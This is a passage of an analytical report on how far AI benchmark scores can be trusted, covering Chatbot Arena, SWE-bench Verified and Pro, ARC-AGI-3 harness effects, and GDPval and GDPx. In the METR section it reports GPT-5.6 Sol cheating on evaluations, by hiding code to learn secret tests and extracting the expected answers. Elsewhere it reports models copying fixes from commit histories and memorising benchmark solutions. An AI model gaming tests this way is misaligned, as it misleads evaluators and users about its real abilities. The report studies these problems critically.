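The 112% relative gain the researchers emphasise is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. If human voters' preferences had changed as much as GPT-4o's did, the gain would be worth about 200 rating points. LMArena objects that no humans voted, and that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the Arena. ArenaHard does reproduce the Arena's ranking closely, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation measures agreement across different models, and the agreement could weaken once a developer trains on similar prompts.

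Another limitation of the experiment is that ordinary conversations from another source might have helped the model just as much, since the rest of the training data covered instruction-following, mathematics, code and several languages. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena-like data improves results on Arena-like prompts without improving general knowledge, but it doesn't show how many points a company would gain on the leaderboard.

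The site also removed older models without telling their developers. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as effectively retired, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Removing models can distort ratings because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and retired models aren't tested on the newer mix. In the researchers' simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. The site retired 88–89% of open models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

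### The rules after Llama 4

Singh and colleagues accused the Arena of an unstated policy that let favoured companies test many versions of a model. LMArena denied this, citing rules on unreleased models that LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, had published in March 2024. LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

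Yet LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear, and a smaller laboratory could not use an option it did not know about. Even if every laboratory knows, a company that can afford to train 27 versions has an advantage over one that can afford only one. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit, such as three versions at a time. By the formula above, three versions still provide about 40% of the advantage of 27, because the first few add the most. Their other main proposal, to publish the score of every version tested, would let readers correct for the remaining advantage.

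LMArena adopted some of the recommendations. It confirmed in the 2025 revision of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that all developers may test multiple versions, and promised a public list of retired models from June of that year. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena had also offered to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

By April 2026, Arena, as the site is now called, had tightened its rules further. If a score includes votes from before a model's release, Arena now treats it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many versions the developer tested. A company can still have a model ranked up to two weeks before its public release, but must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Requiring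 the two models to be identical addresses what went wrong with Maverick more directly than limiting private tests would.

Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

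## SWE-bench Verified: a leading coding score and its withdrawal

Coding benchmarks depend less on taste than Chatbot Arena does, because a program runs the model's code and checks whether it works. From 2024 to early 2026, the leading coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. OpenAI helped create it but later stopped reporting scores on it, after concluding that many of its tests rejected correct answers and that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

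### One task from start to finish

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a fault in an open-source project reports it there as an "issue". Someone then submits a fix, known as a pull request, often with small programs that test it. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the fix into the main code. In 2023, researchers built the original SWE-bench from issues and their merged fixes in 12 Python projects.

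OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1) because it read a variable before giving it a value. The model receives this report and SymPy's code from before the fix. It has to find the fault and edit the code without seeing the tests that determine whether it succeeded.

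A program then applies the model's edit, called a patch, and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and must now pass. In this case, those tests check that kernS returns the right expression for the user's input. The second group passed on the old code and must still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken other features. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

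This test matches the complaint closely, so any correct repair should pass. OpenAI contrasts it with a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether he was missing something. The maintainers decided to have the function warn people that the setting was obsolete, and the test required the exact wording of the warning, which they had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

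### How 500 tasks became the standard

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 tasks from the original set. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious fault. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the hardest as possible. Even so, the developers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

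GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set with the best harness OpenAI tried, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

The benchmark suited launch announcements because it used real bugs from widely used software, people had checked the tasks, and a program could grade the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited it, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Scores depended on the harness, and those in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rose significantly that month after Epoch upgraded its harness.

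### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Because progress had slowed, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Three developers had screened each of these 82 tasks in 2024, and none had reported a serious fault.

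In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One issue requested type information in the diagrams drawn by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests tried to load a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentioned, so they failed any patch that solved the problem but gave the function another name. In 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request had fixed three problems, but the model was told about only one and tested on all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI counts all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown clearly supports this for only 75.

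The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. A programmer who fixed every issue correctly would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, if the tests rejected the answers to all 82 faulty tasks. Counting only the 75 clearer cases would raise that score to 85%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed.

A model could score above this limit, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, a model that solved them and the 418 others would score 89.8%. The audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those may be faulty too, though more likely because their tests are too lenient than because they are too strict.

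CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, gives a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If that is right, the model solved about 470 tasks, including at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized the original fixes, or learned each project's conventions well enough to predict a function's name. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

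OpenAI found evidence that GPT-5.2 drew on its training data when solving a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The task required a parameter called edit_only that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This is weak evidence of contamination, since an experienced Django programmer might also know when the parameter was added.

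The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix, and a separate model checked that its questions did not reveal too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the fix or specific details of the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change. But OpenAI published only selected examples and did not report how many tasks each model had memorized. It also said that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many points memorization added.

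### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Tests can make a model look worse than it is by being too strict, or better by checking too little. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines the second error. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether they would merge each one. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

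The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection does not always mean that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with patches accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers, and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

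The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's own error margins don't include. The adjusted gap would still be substantial across that range, at about 16 points if the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%.

Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Claude Opus 4's failures were more often only a matter of code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR got similar results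 when it counted every patch that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so poor style does not fully explain the gap.

The comparison with people is unfair to the models in one way, because they had a single attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could prevent many of the rejections and does not claim that the models lacked the ability. The setting was also artificial, since maintainers could not run their usual automated checks and may have recognised old human patches. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

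METR's maintainers also looked at the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because METR did not choose these patches at random, and none of OpenAI's published examples from February came from the three projects METR studied. Also, an unfair test lowers a model's score only if the patch was otherwise correct, and many of the patches that failed OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks may have been wrong anyway.

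### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had also benefited from the benchmark in its marketing, promoting GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 with a leading score of 56.4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025).

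The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.3%, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers examined each task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken overall.

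Many of the faults were the same as before, such as tests that demanded unstated details. Some descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI also found tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review.

These lenient tests don't fail correct work, so counting them among the broken tasks would put the limit for an honest solver too low. Without them, about 25% of the benchmark is broken by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents', so an honest solver could score about 75–77%. Fable 5 scored higher. As with SWE-bench Verified, the excess could come from good guesses or from knowledge of the original fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial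 Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

OpenAI was judging benchmarks on which its own models are scored, and its rival Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, as METR noted, and Anthropic held the top SWE-bench Pro score that OpenAI quoted when it withdrew its support. OpenAI also used its own o3 to choose which tasks to audit in February, and using another company's model would have produced a somewhat different set.

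These are good reasons to want an outside audit, but the main findings don't depend on trusting OpenAI. Anyone can read the issue about Pylint's diagrams and see that it never names the function the tests require. OpenAI had helped to build the first benchmark, and it reported contamination in its own model as well as in its competitors'. In the LessWrong thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had separately checked all of SWE-bench Pro estimated that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable, which is close to OpenAI's figures once the lenient tests are left out. That person had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. However, a project page for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists some outdated tests as removed in February, including tests that passed only if the year was 2025.

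### The tests in the latest launches

Companies have since moved to other coding tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its reported coding scores included 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* also gives a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

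FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. OpenAI also used the benchmark when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It said Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "cleaner code style", which METR's maintainers had found lacking in GPT-5.

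### Overfitting or real progress

Overfitting probably explains some of the highest scores, but not most of the rise. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points. If the earliest model failed all 249 tasks the engineers called broken, and Fable 5 passed them all without deserving to, those tasks would account for 34 points. The other 23 would come from tasks the engineers had not called broken. Copying from commit histories could explain some of those 23 points, but nobody has published how many.

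METR's results also count against the idea that models mostly reproduced old fixes from memory. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the models' passing patches, compared with 68% of the original human patches. If the models had mostly copied the originals, the two rates should have been similar. The results cover only models released up to September 2025, and a model can still benefit from remembering part of a fix.

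The patches became more acceptable as test scores rose, but perhaps more slowly than the scores did. METR estimated that the maintainers' adjusted scores improved by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference became smaller and statistically insignificant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. People who use the models for security work, apparently including Valentine, have also noticed a change. Studies of productivity address more directly whether better patches save programmers time.

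Private code offers a cleaner test because models cannot have seen the solutions. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, such as getting a billing system right, from code that companies had licensed to Specific Labs. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 38.8%, or about 31 of 80 attempts if the 640 runs were split equally among the combinations. Ten tasks are too few for a precise ranking, and the low score does not prove that public scores are inflated, because these tasks may be harder. Running models from 2024 and 2025 on the same tasks would show whether progress on private code has been as fast as progress on public benchmarks.

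## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores came from the same model, but the harness used for the higher one let the model keep much more of its earlier thinking from one move to the next.

### A game without instructions

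ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much a model's general knowledge can help.

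The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set.

Finishing a level is not enough for a good score. If h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took, then

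level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the model thinks between them. A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times that baseline, so a finished level earns at least about 4%. Later levels carry more weight, and a model can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others quickly.

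ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though not everyone who tried them did. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among only the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

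### How the two harnesses differ

ARC Prize originally planned to calculate official scores with no harness beyond a short prompt that was the same for every model. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the games. In another game, it had scored 0.0% with or without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses mostly reflected their designers' ingenuity.

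In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official software handicapped its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI found that after every action the software discarded Sol's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. That text contained Sol's plans and its guesses about the rules. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the software dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

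OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning, and it replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises the older part of a long conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both approaches. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

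| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (approx.) | Provider Adapter cost (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

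The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is about the same when both runs use maximum effort, at 36 points. Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it. It also cost less, because it did not have to work out the game again at every move.

A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it played some games well and got stuck in others. ARC Prize's other figures suggest that it mostly got stuck. In 167 combinations of game and effort level, Astra solved the game with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations. Astra must have solved nearly all of them with the Provider Adapter, so it probably solved only about a third with the Standard harness.

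ARC Prize's policy is to test each configuration once, so differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance. All twelve runs also cost more than $10,000, the policy's limit for a single run.

### Who built the Provider Adapter

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the second harness "proprietary" and inaccessible to rival developers, and Willison described it as OpenAI's custom harness. ARC Prize, which ran the tests, however, presents the Provider Adapter as one of its two standing test conditions. In this condition, a model uses the context-management features that its provider, in Astra's case OpenAI, designed. ARC Prize says it documents both approaches in its open-source testing repository and its policy.

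OpenAI therefore designed the features that made the difference, and calls the set-up "our responses API harness" in its launch post. An API lets other companies' software use a model, and the Responses API is the newer of two that OpenAI offers. Any developer who pays for access can use both settings. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, anyone with the necessary access keys can also run the benchmark's software on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

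ARC Prize could test Claude with features Anthropic designed, because its definition isn't limited to OpenAI. Live Science is right in the narrow sense that Anthropic can't attach OpenAI's memory features to Claude.

### What OpenAI claimed and what the press printed

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The post's results table listed this score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but not that the other two scores came from the official harness or that Astra had scored 62.7% on it.

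Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7%, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's score was about twice Opus 5's and eight times Sol's, so OpenAI had an impressive result to report without mixing the two conditions. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had also published a score of 38.3% for Sol with the same two settings. That score was on the public games, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that much of the apparent jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the harness.

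The launch post also quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This is accurate for the run that scored 98.6%, which used the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, but the quotation doesn't include either detail.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at a news conference that day, saying that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no such formal claim. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real-world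 problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, was also impressed, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key unknown was how robust the ability would prove elsewhere.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage, like that of many others, compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without any caveat. Business Standard reported both of Astra's scores the day after the launch and advised readers to attach a caveat whenever they quoted the higher one. In its own announcement on social media, ARC Prize gave the 63% score first and the 99% score second.

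According to Live Science, Fortune reported that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, which makes the change look less suspicious. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level, so it probably replaced one run with another. This rule favours lucky runs, as does reporting the best of many versions on Chatbot Arena, but the possible gain here is small. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication, including Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%.

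### The case for each score

The Standard harness runs every model through the same simple interface, so a difference between two models' scores can't come from one company's better memory software. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

A common interface can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and removing it may hurt them more than it hurts a model that writes its plans in its visible replies. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the complaint in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if they were not developed for the benchmark and all API users can use them. He still ruled out harnesses built to solve it. ARC Prize also tries to give people and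 models the same test, and the people could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, which supports OpenAI's argument.

The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer made for it. This is closer to what a customer buys, and the gain is hard to attribute to clever harness design. The hand-built harness of early 2026 helped in one game and had no effect in another, whereas the two general settings helped Astra across 55 games that OpenAI was not supposed to have seen. The approach is weaker when companies use different settings, which Chollet called "a potential parity issue". He would accept this if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

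Neither score rules out training on games that resemble the benchmark. ARC Prize believes that models were trained, deliberately or not, on data resembling the two earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 used those versions' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. OpenAI says that its changes to the harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this assurance does not cover Astra's training.

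### Do buyers get the higher-scoring set-up?

OpenAI said in July that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product, already used both settings. Developers can get them in their own software through the Responses API, where a program keeps the reasoning by passing along the identifier of the previous response. Developers who still use the older Chat Completions interface may get something closer to the Standard harness. For customers of another company's product, the settings depend on which interface that company chose, and customers usually can't tell which one it uses.

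Even OpenAI's own products do not exactly match the tested setup. OpenAI warns in its launch post that ChatGPT's results may differ slightly from the reported scores. It also describes a new method for Codex in which Astra keeps notes and searches its earlier work instead of relying on a single summary. The method was experimental and optional at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

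Buyers also need to know whether skill at unfamiliar games carries over to other work. Whatever allowed Astra to master the games made almost no difference on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9.

### Harness effects on other tests

The gap between Astra's two scores is unusually large, but smaller gaps are common. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Leading models are often only a few points apart on such tests. Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

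The harness matters less when a model only has to answer a question. Epoch also tried different prompts and settings with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on the science test GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The test has only 198 questions, so a single run has a sampling error of about six points either way, and scores varied by as much when Epoch repeated the test with the same setup.

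The choice of API can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own API and the standard one. Epoch found that some companies that host open-weight models cut answers short or returned errors, which can count as wrong answers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computer running the test can by itself move coding scores by several points.

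### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with the model and harness fixed, a score can depend on what the evaluator counts as success. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, before the dispute over the model's ARC-AGI-3 results. METR gives a model software tasks that take people from minutes to a day. It then estimates the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

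Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
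|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose that in ten attempts at a long task, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if it discards them and 70% if it counts them as successes. This choice can greatly change an estimate of the task length at which success falls to 50%.

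METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so the interval for the middle figure runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

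All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR adds that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

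## Whether higher scores mean more finished work: GDPval, GDPx and studies of programmers

Fixing bugs and playing unfamiliar games are at best samples of the work buyers want done. Two benchmarks instead use assignments modelled on paid work, but their results suggest very different levels of ability. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, on which the best model nearly matched experienced professionals. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, on which no model initially scored above 12%, although models had improved greatly in between. Studies of programmers find that AI has increased the amount of code people write much more than the amount of software they release.

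### GDPval: finished documents, judged blind

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), the OpenAI team behind the test, say its tasks cover most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work on which the tasks are based. The full set has 1,320 tasks, according to the team's poster, *GDPval*, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

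In each task, the model receives instructions and usually some reference files, and must produce a finished piece of work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one example, a task for the sound technician of a touring band. The model must draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, loudspeaker and amplifier, with a numbered list of inputs and outputs. The instructions specify which singers use earpieces, where the drummer wants a loudspeaker, which extra instruments the bass player brings and what labels to print beside each musician's equipment.

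An expert then compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and explains in writing which is better. *GDPVAL* (2025), a blog post about the benchmark, gives the best initial result as 47.6%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That figure includes ties as well as wins, so the experts preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models rose on the same measure from about 12% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about 39% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a test on which a competitor's model scored highest.

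Judging finished work is hard even for experts. Under30CEO, a business site, reports that GDPval's human judges agreed only 71% of the time. Two competent managers can prefer different versions of the same plan, so a small lead on such a test may reflect the judges' tastes as much as the quality of the work.

The most recent results come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of GDPval. It gives models a command line and web access, compares their work in blind pairs, and calculates ratings like those on Chatbot Arena. As of 26 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three could easily be different.

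These ratings don't show how the models compare with people. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points and rates the other models relative to it. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points means it would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model. It could do so whether both models were better or worse than a professional.

### GDPx: eight hours in a simulated workplace

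*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that GDPval is out of date because OpenAI designed it before agents (models that work through many steps on their own) were widely used. But the paper says GDPval and its derivatives are still the most popular general-purpose benchmarks in launch announcements, including those for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6.

They also disagree with OpenAI about which work to test. GDPval's occupations come from the largest sectors of the economy. Kan and colleagues think AI companies will earn most of their early revenue in a few fields where an expensive model pays for itself. GDPx therefore covers chip design, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and "recursive self-improvement", in which models work on improving AI. They deliberately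 left out government, real estate and insurance.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* has 206 tasks from 14 companies, according to its website. Under30CEO reports that each task is set in a simulated workplace and usually has an eight-hour time limit. In one finance task, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior employee would.

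Each model attempts every task three times. Its score is the average per attempt, and all eleven fields count equally. Where possible, models ran in their own developer's software, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. For example, Opus 5.5 used Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra used Codex. The scores therefore compare products more than models alone, as do the Provider Adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3.

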